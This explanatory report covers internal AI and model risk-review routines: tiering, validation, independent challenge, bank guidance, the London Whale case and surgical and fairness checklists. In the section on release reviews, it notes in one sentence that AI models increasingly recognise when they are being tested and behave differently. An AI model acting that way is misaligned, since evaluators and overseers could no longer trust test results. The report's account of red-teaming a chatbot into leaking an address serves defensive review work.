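# Routines for AI risk review inside companies

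## What a risk-review routine consists of

A risk-review routine is a repeatable procedure for checking an AI system for risk. It specifies in advance when the check happens, who does it, what criteria they use, and whether they can stop the system. Companies that develop AI run these routines on their own models, while those that only use AI run them on the chatbots, fraud filters and hiring tools they buy. The general form comes from fields that established ways of managing risk much earlier, such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

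Without a fixed routine, a company has to trust the people who build the system. They usually know its weak points better than any reviewer, but near a launch date they tend to lack time and any reason to look for problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a company delaying a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. A routine does not remove this commercial pressure, but it means that a hurried team has to skip a step openly, when it might otherwise forget it.

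Routines also make reviews more consistent. If two teams in one company each build a chatbot, and one team's lead worries about privacy while the other's worries about rude answers, relying on their judgment alone will leave the two products with different gaps. A routine also leaves a record, so that after an accident someone can find out what the reviewers knew and who accepted the risk.

Review routines take staff time and delay launches, and people can fill in a form without thinking about it. No one has measured the benefit well, either. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how AI risk management performs in the real world, partly because there is so little incident reporting. The case for routines therefore rests mostly on reasoning like the above and on what particular companies' reviews have caught or missed.

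Risk management standards use different terms, but they typically divide the work into four parts. An organisation identifies what could go wrong. It analyses how likely and how serious each risk is, and evaluates the result against its criteria. It mitigates the risks it finds too large. It also governs the whole process by allocating responsibility, keeping documents and connecting the findings to decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses five stages: it adds planning at the start, separates analysis from evaluation, and leaves out governance to keep its scope manageable. The main substantive difference is planning, when an organisation decides how much risk it will accept. The order matters because a team that picks its acceptable error rate after seeing the test results will probably pick one it has already met.

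### The parts in order

A hypothetical furniture retailer wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns. The bot will run on a language model rented from a vendor and will read customers' order records. The customer-service team would also like it to issue refunds of up to £50 without a human agent.

The routine starts with an inventory of every AI system the company builds, buys or uses, with a named owner for each. Everything else depends on this inventory, because nobody can review a system they don't know about. The retailer adds the chatbot when the project gets a budget. While compiling the inventory, it discovers that its returns department has been using an AI tool for months to summarise complaints.

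The next part is a trigger, the event or date that starts a review. The retailer has four: a planned launch, a significant change, an incident, and the passing of six months. People may disagree about what counts as a significant change, so the retailer defines it as a new model version, a new source of data or a new power to act. In this case, the planned launch starts the review.

Tiering means sorting systems by risk so that the riskier ones get deeper review. An internal tool that drafts product descriptions goes in the lowest tier and needs a one-page form. The chatbot goes in the highest tier because it talks to the public, reads personal data and can move money. If the team drops refunds to get a lighter review, it removes some of the risk before the review begins. But the same incentive can lead a team to understate its system's risk, so someone outside the team should check its answers.

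The team then gathers evidence. It writes an impact assessment, a structured document that describes the system, who could be harmed and how the team will reduce the harm. The harms it lists include the bot revealing one customer's address to another and promising refunds the company does not give. Before testing, the team sets its pass marks at no disclosures and fewer than one wrong statement of refund policy per 100 conversations. It then runs 600 test conversations and finds no disclosures and four wrong statements, so the bot passes.

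Independent challenge is critical review by competent people who did not build the system and have the standing to force changes. The retailer gives the job to an analyst from its fraud team, who raises two objections. First, when a tester sees no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 600 trials that is 0.5%, or up to 50 disclosures a month at 10,000 conversations a month. Second, the testers were all polite. She spends an afternoon posing as a customer who has lost her order number, and on the ninth attempt the bot gives her a stranger's delivery address. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its flaws. Bengio and colleagues say that its results can vary a good deal with who is on the team and what instructions they get, and that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

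The team now requires customers to log in before the bot can open an order record. The analyst repeats her attack, and it fails. The project has reached a gate, a point it may not pass until a named person or body approves. In this company, that person is the operations director. She can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions, and she approves on condition that a human agent confirms every refund for the first three months. The bot will still sometimes misstate the refund policy. This is a residual risk, one that remains after safeguards are in place, and the director accepts it in writing under her own name.

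The retailer's rules require tests in every language its customers use, but the Polish-speaking testers are away until three weeks after launch. The director grants an exception, which is a recorded decision to proceed without completing a required step. The record includes the reason, an owner and an expiry date, and human agents handle the Polish conversations until that date. Exceptions without expiry dates tend to become permanent. Many identical exceptions suggest that the rule is wrong or that nobody has paid for the staff to follow it.

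After launch, two employees monitor the bot by reading 200 conversations a week and tracking complaints and refunds. The team has written down in advance the numbers at which it would switch the bot off. In the fourth month, the vendor replaces the underlying model. The retailer has not changed its own code, but a new model version is on its list of triggers, so the team reruns the 600 conversations. Wrong statements about refunds have risen from four to 19, or about 3%, which is well past the pass mark. The team therefore goes back to the old version while it rewrites the bot's instructions. At the six-month review, the team finds that customers have begun asking whether their bunk beds are under a safety recall, a question nobody designed the bot to answer.

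### Release reviews, recurring checks and written norms

The retailer has been relying on different kinds of checks that are not interchangeable. Only a review before release can stop a harm before it reaches a customer. Monitoring would probably have exposed the address leak too, but only after a stranger had the address. Changes are also easiest before release, and the company can still refuse to release the system. However, reviewers see the system only on one day and under test conditions. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluations miss risks from new uses, and that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Such recognition is a serious problem with the most capable models but a minor one with a furniture bot.

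A recurring check catches what has changed since the launch, such as the vendor's new model or the questions about bunk beds. It can also catch systems that never went through a gate, like the complaint summariser. Scheduled checks have an advantage over checks triggered by events, because they don't depend on somebody noticing an event. However, a fault that appears the week after a six-monthly review can do harm for nearly six months before the next one.

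Written norms are standing rules about what staff must or must not do, for example that nobody may paste customer records into an AI tool that is missing from the inventory. They apply to conduct that project reviews don't cover. An employee who pastes a complaint letter into a free chatbot doesn't trigger a review, because nothing is being launched. Norms also settle some questions before design begins. If the company forbids AI systems to refuse a refund without a human, no team will spend time building one that does. But a norm doesn't itself include a check on whether people follow it.

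### Two general documents

The best-known general guide in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map (establish the context and possible impacts), measure, and manage (act on the results). Each function has desired outcomes, for instance that an organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems and that people other than the front-line developers take part in regular assessments. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist, and organisations decide which to take, how often to review, and how much risk to tolerate. Version 1.0, from January 2023, is still current and remains voluntary. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency is revising it and has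 added a profile for generative AI (July 2024) and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure (April 2026). The White House has ordered part of the revision. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change are to be removed.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation directs its work with AI. ISO/IEC published it in December 2023 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), and companies can seek certification against its requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical Indian edition. An organisation must set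 criteria for acceptable risk and design its assessments so that repeated ones give "consistent, valid and comparable results". Designated managers must approve the residual risks. The organisation must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and must audit itself. It must also list the controls it uses and justify leaving out any in the standard's annex. The "planned intervals" could be a month or three years, and according to its introduction the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". The 2023 requirements remain current, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the European and UK adoption, changes none of them.

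Most parts of a routine have a counterpart in both documents, though neither presents them as a sequence. NIST has published a mapping between its framework and the final draft of the standard. The table below lists the chatbot's steps beside the closest passages in the two documents.

| Part of the routine | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Govern 1.6 | Records of data, tools, computing and staff (B.4) |
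| Trigger and repeat review | Govern 1.5: the organisation sets the frequency | Planned intervals or significant change (8.2, 8.4) |
| Tiering | Govern 1.3: effort follows risk tolerance | Risk criteria (6.1.1) |
| Evidence | Measure 2 | Risk and impact assessments (6.1.2, 6.1.4) |
| Independent challenge | Measure 1.3 | Nearest match: impartial internal auditors (9.2) |
| Decision | Go/no-go decision after Map; residual risk within tolerance (Measure 2.6) | Managers approve residual risk (6.1.3); release criteria (B.6.2.5) |
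| Exceptions | Nearest match: a record of risks left unmeasured (Measure 1.1) | A process for exceptions to policy (B.2.2) |
| Monitoring | Measure 2.4 | Operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6) |

Independent challenge is the part of the routine that fits least well. Auditors under ISO/IEC 42001 examine whether the management system works, which is a different job from the fraud analyst's attempt to break one chatbot before launch. Bank supervisors put more weight on independent challenge. The AI framework for bank examiners from the OCC (2026), a US regulator, covers it and internal audit under a separate heading.

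### Frontier safety frameworks

The retailer knows roughly what its chatbot can do, but a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address systems with a limited range of tasks. Frontier developers have therefore written their own rules, called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it must do when it finds them.

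Most of these policies work through if-then commitments. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten its security and its controls on use. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish such frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The chip maker NVIDIA sorts models into five risk levels. At the bottom two, engineers only document the evaluation results. The fourth requires approval from a business unit leader, and the fifth from an independent committee.

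The commitments have had some effect. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they added safeguards as a precaution. But the frameworks differ in where the thresholds lie and how often developers must test, and they rarely state the kind of numerical risk limit that is normal in aviation or nuclear power.

That variety reflects a trade-off every routine faces between uniform rules and rules fitted to each organisation. Uniform rules let outsiders compare companies and make it harder for a company to relax a requirement when it becomes inconvenient. But they don't suit every case. NVIDIA's committee would be excessive for a tool that drafts sofa descriptions, and an afternoon of posing as a customer would not show whether a model can help build a weapon. Fitted rules avoid this problem, but they let each company set its own standard while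 it is under competitive pressure to move quickly. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, so for now developers largely judge their own decisions.

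## Banks: fifteen years of checking models

Large US banks had formal routines for checking their quantitative models before most of today's AI developers existed. A bank uses models to decide who gets a credit card, to estimate how many borrowers will default, and to measure how much its traders could lose in a day. Most of these models use ordinary statistics, and some use machine learning. A mistake in either kind can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices.

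In April 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, issued joint guidance on this "model risk". Bankers call it SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it. It covered every kind of model, whereas earlier guidance had covered particular kinds. Guidance for examining credit-scoring models, for example, went back to 1997, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted SR 11-7 in 2017.

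### The routine under SR 11-7

A bank following the guidance began with an inventory of the models it was using or developing and those it had recently retired. For each model, the bank recorded its purpose, who was responsible for it and when it was last validated.

Validation came next, normally before anyone used the model. The developer handed over the model with its documentation, and validators examined the assumptions, reran the tests and often built a simpler model to see whether the two agreed. They also compared the model's past predictions with what had happened, which bankers call back-testing. Suppose a model estimates a daily loss that a trading desk should exceed on only 5% of days. Over 250 trading days, about a year, the validators would expect 12 or 13 larger losses. If they count 30, the model is understating the risk. Validators could attach conditions and a deadline to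 their approval.

SR 11-7 used the term "effective challenge" for independent challenge. It called for validators with skill, standing and the right incentives, so a validator whose bonus rose with the trading desk's profits was a poor choice. Standing is hard to secure in a bank, because a validator can be independent and correct and still lose the argument to a trader who earns ten times as much.

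After approval, the bank watched for changes in its markets, products or customers that might affect the model. It also reviewed every model at least once a year, though this review could simply confirm that the earlier validation still held. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require annual validation, which suggests that some banks or examiners had thought it did.

Even the lighter version takes a lot of staff time when a bank has many models. A hypothetical bank with 2,000 models that spends three working days on each annual review needs 6,000 working days a year, or about 27 full-time analysts, not counting work on new models.

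### How the London Whale's risk model passed review

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that people in the market called him the London Whale.

The bank limited the portfolio's risk partly through value at risk (VaR), a daily loss figure of the 5% kind described above. In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its $95 million limit and helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Senior managers raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. The office was counting on a new VaR model, which it had begun developing in 2011 because its staff thought the old one overstated the risk. They may have believed this, but a lower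 figure would also clearly help them stay within the limit.

A management task force at the bank investigated what happened and reported in January 2013, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report that March. The task force found that the employee who built the new model had never built a VaR model before and had not received the support he asked for.

His model went to the bank's independent validators, the Model Review Group, and the investment office pressed them to finish quickly. The task force found some evidence that the validators sped up their review, and thought they might have become more willing to overlook flaws as a result. The validators required only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results well enough.

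The validators did notice the main practical weakness, which was that staff calculated VaR by copying and pasting data between Excel spreadsheets. They called the process "error prone" but approved the model on January 30, with an action plan for the investment office to automate the calculation. They had no basis for thinking that the office could do this on schedule. The office never automated the calculation, and neither the validators nor the office's own risk managers checked whether it had.

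The new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach without the office selling any positions, and it left room for more trades. The Senate investigators found that the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value during the first quarter of 2012.

The spreadsheets also contained a mistake in simple arithmetic. To measure how much a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates:

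(new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives 10 ÷ 105, or about 9.5%. The spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change it calculated this way and made the market look half as volatile as it was. VaR also fell by about half, but the new method was supposed to produce lower figures even without mistakes, and the task force could not establish how much the error contributed.

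In May the bank withdrew the model and went back to the old one. The bank had reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter, but under the old model the figure was $129 million. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. US and British regulators later fined the bank about $920 million.

It is hard to say how much of the loss to attribute to the model review. The traders lost the money, and a correct VaR figure might not have stopped them. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and most did not lead anyone to reduce the positions. But warnings from the VaR limit had reached the bank's most senior managers, and the new model stopped those warnings when they were needed.

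SR 11-7, which warned that spreadsheets were "particularly prone to model risk", had been in force for nine months when the validators approved the model. The bank had a validation team and an approval gate, and the team had identified the weakness that later caused trouble. But nobody was responsible for coming back and switching the model off if the condition was still unmet. The retailer's director in the earlier example put an expiry date on her exception to avoid this problem.

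Some risk managers in the investment office also did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge its practices, and its risk committee met infrequently. The office's chief risk officer had started early in 2012 and was learning the job while the traders were building the positions.

A board committee reviewed the task force's work and agreed with its substance, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to the US securities regulator. The bank replaced the senior managers responsible for the loss and took back as much pay as it could from those most immediately involved. The board halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay, from $23 million to $11.5 million. It also decided that its risk committee should get more systematic reports on significant model risk and on model approvals, and that the chief risk officer should not be hired or fired without that committee's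 agreement. This last change strengthens the risk officer's standing, because it is harder for a chief executive to pressure a risk officer he or she cannot dismiss alone.

### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge almost unchanged. It also keeps inventories and validation before first use, though the agencies now describe these as things banks commonly or generally do. More significantly, each bank now decides how much of the routine a given model needs.

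Four terms guide the decision. A model's *inherent risk* comes from its complexity, its assumptions, and the quality and quantity of its data. Its *exposure* is how much its output affects the bank's business decisions, which the bank can often measure by the size of the portfolio involved. Its *purpose* is what the bank uses it for, and models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier. Exposure and purpose together determine *materiality*. Overall model risk is inherent risk considered together with materiality. The agencies give no formula for combining these and no numerical threshold for materiality.

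Two invented models at a bank with $120 billion in assets show how the tiering works.

| | Mortgage-loss model | Branch-staffing model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Expected yearly losses on $40 billion of home loans | Expected customer visits at 140 branches |
| Inherent risk | Moderate: simple statistics, but no housing crash in the data | Fairly high: machine learning with 90 inputs |
| Exposure | Large: predicting losses of 0.8% when they turn out to be 1.2% leaves a gap of $160 million | Small: overstaffing by 5% adds $3 million to a $60 million payroll |
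| Purpose | Setting reserves and meeting regulatory requirements | Planning shifts |
| Materiality | High | Low |
| Review | Full validation before use, then quarterly comparison with actual losses | Inventory entry and a monthly check of forecasts against visits |

The staffing model is the more complicated of the two but gets the lighter review, which is sensible because an overstaffed branch is a small problem that the manager will notice within days. If a bank considers a model immaterial, the Federal Reserve accepts that the bank may only need to identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. Suppose the bank later uses the visit forecasts to choose which 30 branches to close. The model's tier should then change, because its exposure and purpose have changed even though its code has not. But someone has to notice the new use, and the executive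 planning the closures may not know that the bank has a model inventory.

The agencies also ask banks to consider risk across models. If two models rely on the same forecast of local employment, one bad forecast will distort both, and reviewers who check each model separately could easily miss this.

The mortgage-loss model would go through the three parts of validation that SR 26-2 carries over from 2011. *Conceptual soundness* concerns the design and the evidence for it. The validators would notice that the data begin in 2012, after US house prices had stopped falling, and ask how the model could predict what borrowers do when their homes are worth less than their loans. *Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with results. Borrowers can take years to default, so the validators might fit the model on loans made before 2019 and test it on later ones. *Ongoing monitoring* looks for changes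 after approval, such as a new product for self-employed borrowers, who were not in the model's data. If the predictions drift away from actual losses, the bank can rebuild the model or apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to its output, such as adding a fifth to the predicted losses until the new version is ready.

A bank sometimes needs to use a model before it can validate it. SR 11-7 allowed this when the data for validation did not exist, provided the bank told the model's users and added other controls. The new guidance gives urgent business need as an example of a reason to use a model before validation. After a hurricane, a bank might need to estimate within a week how many borrowers in the area will miss payments. The Federal Reserve describes sound practice in such a case as paying closer attention to the model's limitations, informing the people affected, and choosing controls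 such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

The hurricane model seems a fair use of this provision. But JPMorgan's investment office would also have called its need urgent, because a temporary limit was about to expire. As sensible controls, it could have kept running the old VaR model alongside the new one and kept the limit tied to the higher figure until the automation was finished. The agencies' examples of controls would permit that, but SR 26-2 doesn't set a deadline for completing a late validation, so a bank that wants one has to write it into its own policy.

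Banks also buy many of their models, and vendors often keep the code, data or methods secret. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which reproduces the 2026 text, still lists validating vendor products as an important part of the routine. The bank or an outside party should understand the product's design, development data and performance, and then keep comparing its output with real results. If the bank customises the product, it should document and justify the changes. For example, a bank that cannot see how a vendor's credit score works can still run it on 50,000 of its own old loans and check whether borrowers with low scores defaulted more often. The bank will learn whether the score works on those customers, but much less about when it might stop working.

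### What banks no longer have to do

SR 26-2 no longer calls for models to be reviewed at least once a year. The timing and frequency of validation now depend on the model's purpose and method, how much it changes, what data exist and other practical constraints.

The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. When the FDIC adopted SR 11-7, it set a rough threshold of $1 billion. Smaller banks may still find the new guidance relevant if they have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

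The agencies write in SR 26-2 that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". The change is smaller than it looks, because SR 11-7 was also guidance, and in 2021 the agencies had adopted rules saying that examiners would not criticise banks merely for departing from guidance. A footnote in SR 26-2 also still allows supervisory action for violations of law, or for unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If a bank has not validated its mortgage-loss model, an examiner therefore can't object simply because SR 26-2 describes validation. The examiner has to argue that the omission is unsafe, which is harder to do before anything has gone wrong.

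There is a good case for the looser approach. A validator who spends three days confirming that the staffing model still predicts footfall has three fewer days for the mortgage book. A team that has signed off 200 harmless models in a row is probably less alert when it checks the next one. The London Whale is poor evidence for annual reviews, because the faulty VaR model was in use for just over three months and a yearly review would very likely have come after the losses. A monthly comparison with the old model would have been far more useful, and the new guidance encourages banks to monitor material models at whatever frequency suits them.

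The agencies also argue that a practice that works at one bank can fail at another. A bank with six models and one statistician cannot copy JPMorgan's validation department and would gain little from trying to.

The case against the weaker guidance starts with who decides whether a model needs another review. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to re-examine a profitable model could cite the review schedule. Now the validator may have to persuade the model's owner that a review is worth the trouble, and the owner will often have more influence. JPMorgan's validators appear to have given in to pressure even under SR 11-7, and weaker guidance seems unlikely to have helped them resist.

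Banks also have to judge whether a model is material, and they can get this wrong without noticing. The old annual review covered every model, so a bank had a regular chance to discover that the staffing forecasts were now being used to decide which branches to close. Under the new approach, a bank will catch such a change only if it put the right warning sign in its monitoring plan when it first classified the model.

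Independence is a smaller worry. The Federal Reserve now writes that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on the organisational structure of the risk function. SR 11-7 had also treated independence as a means to good incentives, to be judged by what validators actually did. JPMorgan shows why separation on the organisation chart is not enough, because its Model Review Group had that separation from the investment office. A bank looking for savings might still take the new wording as permission to move validators into the business lines they review.

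The change probably makes little difference for the largest models at the largest banks, because those banks have the staff, the policies and in some cases the experience of a large loss. The danger is greater for models that start small. A bank could deal with much of this danger with little effort by keeping a short annual check for every model in its inventory, limited to whether the use, the data or the size of the decisions has changed. At 15 minutes each, checking 2,000 models would take 500 hours, roughly a third of one analyst's year.

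### Generative AI is outside the guidance

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It therefore applies to a machine-learning system that scores card payments for fraud, but not to a language model that drafts replies to customers or an agent that can move money between accounts. The agencies say they excluded generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

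A language model outside the scope of SR 26-2 may still need testing if it supplies inputs to a model that is in scope. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read payslips and pass each applicant's income to a conventional credit model. The language model is out of scope, but the credit model is in scope and the quality of its inputs is part of its inherent risk, so a validator who takes the guidance seriously will have to test how often the language model misreads a payslip. If a loan officer instead reads a summary written by the same language model and makes the decision alone, nothing in SR 26-2 calls for that test, although a misread income could do the applicant the same harm.

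One reason to treat generative AI separately is that back-testing needs an outcome to compare with the prediction, and a letter to a customer has no equivalent of a default rate. People have to define what a bad letter is and then read a sample, as the furniture retailer's staff did with their chatbot. An agent may also take a different route each time it does a task, so testing one route gives limited assurance about the others. If a bank rents its model, the vendor may replace it after the validation, as the retailer's did. Had the agencies extended the 2026 text to cover these systems, banks might have produced validation reports that looked thorough but missed most of the risk.

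The parts of the routine that have held up best don't depend on statistics. A bank can list its language models in an inventory, tier them by what they are allowed to do, and give a competent outsider the power to stop them. The Federal Reserve could have recommended these steps without settling how to measure a chatbot's accuracy. Leaving generative AI out of SR 26-2 deprives a bank's risk staff of a shared text to cite when a business line wants to launch an agent next week, and they are most likely to need one when the technology is new. The omission doesn't remove any legal duty from banks, because SR 26-2 is not binding.

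The agencies have started to address the gap. According to the OCC, when they issued SR 26-2 they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and doesn't set expectations. The agencies published an earlier request on AI in March 2021, when they still listed the 2011 guidance among the relevant documents. The OCC's 2026 framework for examiners does at least address AI specifically.

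Until the agencies settle on something more specific, a bank has to write its own rules for these systems. The simplest approach is to apply the existing materiality test, based on what the system can affect and what the bank uses it for. A tool that suggests titles for internal slides would then need little more than an inventory entry. An agent authorized to release payments would need tests before launch, a cap on the amounts it can move, and a validator who can suspend it without asking the payments team.

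## Checklists and impact assessments in AI product teams

Many technology companies review AI products with checklists and forms, but hardly anyone has tested whether review routines prevent harm. Bank validators test a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Testing a review routine similarly requires counting the harm with and without it. Surgeons have done this for a short checklist, and their results are relevant to technology companies that use checklists to review AI.

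### What surgeons found when they measured a checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and count the sponges at the end. They also introduce themselves by name and role.

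Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Staff skipped fewer steps, which may explain some of the improvement. The share of patients who received all six steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital that share was 94% both before and after, and complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Some of that fall may have been chance. Haynes and colleagues also thought the pause for introductions and briefings might have helped, and they could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people do better work because they know someone is studying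 them.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used this as a natural experiment. It compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals, from three months before and three months after each hospital adopted its checklist, excluding the three months on either side of adoption. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after.

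This doesn't prove the checklist was useless. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it amounts to about 64 lives among the 106,370 later operations. But the interval excludes a reduction close to the halving of deaths at the eight hospitals.

One possible reason is that Ontario's surgical teams did not really use the list. After June 2010 the province's hospitals together reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but these were self-reports. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Patients there had lower odds of dying than before only if the team had completed the whole list. That comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, because teams are probably more likely to skip items in an emergency,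 when the patient is already in danger. Urbach and colleagues think this selection accounts for much of the difference.

The way hospitals introduced the list may also have mattered. Each of the eight pilot hospitals had a local project leader, support from its administration and a visit from the main researchers. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. Most of the other studies with large improvements had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer one.

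Alternatively, the surgical checklist may do less than the 2009 results suggested. The eight-hospital study had no control group, and hospitals that see improvements are more likely to publish them. Even in that study, the fall in the death rate from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four hospitals in richer countries, one of them in Toronto, could have been due to chance.

Later evidence is mixed but somewhat encouraging. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement in complications after surgery. In 2015 Haugen and colleagues published a trial at two Norwegian hospitals in which surgical departments adopted the checklist in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist probably helps when a team uses it properly. But Ontario had near-perfect compliance figures and no clear fall in deaths, so a company can't infer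 from its completion rate that its reviews are working.

### A fairness checklist that practitioners helped to write

Whether an AI system treats people fairly can't be checked by counting, the way a nurse counts surgical sponges. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) asked whether a checklist could still help. They worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, mostly product managers, engineers and data scientists.

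In initial interviews, 14 people described how their teams dealt with fairness, and little of it resembled a routine. An engineer might spot a problem and mention it to whoever sat nearby. One practitioner complained that there was no checkpoint where people were expected to object, so raising a concern meant being the "annoying squeaky wheel". Others feared that speaking up would hurt their careers.

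The researchers drafted a checklist and took it to workshops with 38 people, who attached notes suggesting changes and coloured dots marking the items their teams would find easy or hard. The researchers then revised the draft, showed a second round of participants storyboards of how a company might use the checklist well or badly, and revised it again.

The final version of the checklist follows a product through six stages, from the first idea to changes after launch. Many earlier AI ethics checklists were organised by principle, such as transparency. Practitioners wanted items they could address when work already paused, such as during a design review, and questions that would start a discussion. One open-ended item asks the team to scrutinise its plans for harms to different groups and weigh those harms against the benefits.

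The checklist contains no pass marks, because practitioners expected teams to game them. However, the furniture retailer's limit on wrong refund statements gave it a clear reason to go back to the old model. A team with only a prompt to scrutinise its errors could have discussed the increase and kept the new model. Pass marks seem better for harms a team can count, such as a speech recogniser making more mistakes with some accents, and open questions seem better for deciding whether the company should build the product at all.

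Participants expected particular trouble with getting the views of the different groups a system might affect and with monitoring fairness after launch. They lacked both money and good methods for getting those views. Their teams already tracked revenue, speed and the number of users, but even teams that tested for unfair results before a release often had no process for doing so afterwards.

One benefit participants hoped for was that people would be less likely to be seen as troublemakers for raising problems if a checklist required them to do so. One participant had seen this happen with accessibility checks, which test whether people with disabilities can use a product. For a while after the company introduced the checks, teams still launched products with known problems, but later they began to hold launches back. The written list helped, though participants thought such lists would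 work only if senior managers made the subject a priority.

Madaio and colleagues had not piloted the finished checklist with product teams when they published it. Their study is good evidence of what practitioners wanted from a checklist, but it does not show whether using the checklist makes products fairer.

### Fitting the checklist to a product

Teams that use a general checklist have to do a lot of work to tailor it. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this work by interviewing 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Each practitioner described a recent project, adapted the 2020 checklist while thinking aloud, and sketched how a team would use it. Only three had used the checklist before, so many of the answers were predictions.

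Teams first had to change the checklist's content. One healthcare practitioner would add items on the US law that protects patients' records. Their team already went through an ethics checklist when a project began, sometimes during a half-day kickoff meeting. Others wanted to skip stages or group the items by theme. Adapting a form can also introduce errors. In earlier research, a team edited a template for documenting one dataset, then reused it for a second dataset it thought was similar. The edited template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset.

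The team then had to turn questions into tasks. One item was the question of whom the system would give power to or take power from. A participant liked the question but expected colleagues to ask what they should do about it. The retailer would face the same difficulty with an instruction to monitor its chatbot for fairness. Somebody would have to turn that instruction into a task, such as comparing the rates of wrong answers in Polish and English conversations every month, assign it to a named person, and decide how large a gap was acceptable.

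Participants also wanted the checklist inside the tools and reviews they already used. One suggested adding fairness questions to the existing privacy review, because staff were tired of reviews. This would save time, but reviewers who are used to privacy questions may give fairness less attention. In project-management software, a team marks a task as finished once, but a fairness check may need repeating whenever the data or the users change.

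The hardest question was who would make the decisions. Participants generally expected product managers to adapt the checklist, with help from data scientists. But they didn't know who should judge whether a team had completed an item properly, or who could stop a project after a bad result. Several wanted an expert to approve the work, but most said their teams had nobody qualified to do so. These teams had a list of evidence to gather but no gate or independent challenge, in the terms used for the chatbot.

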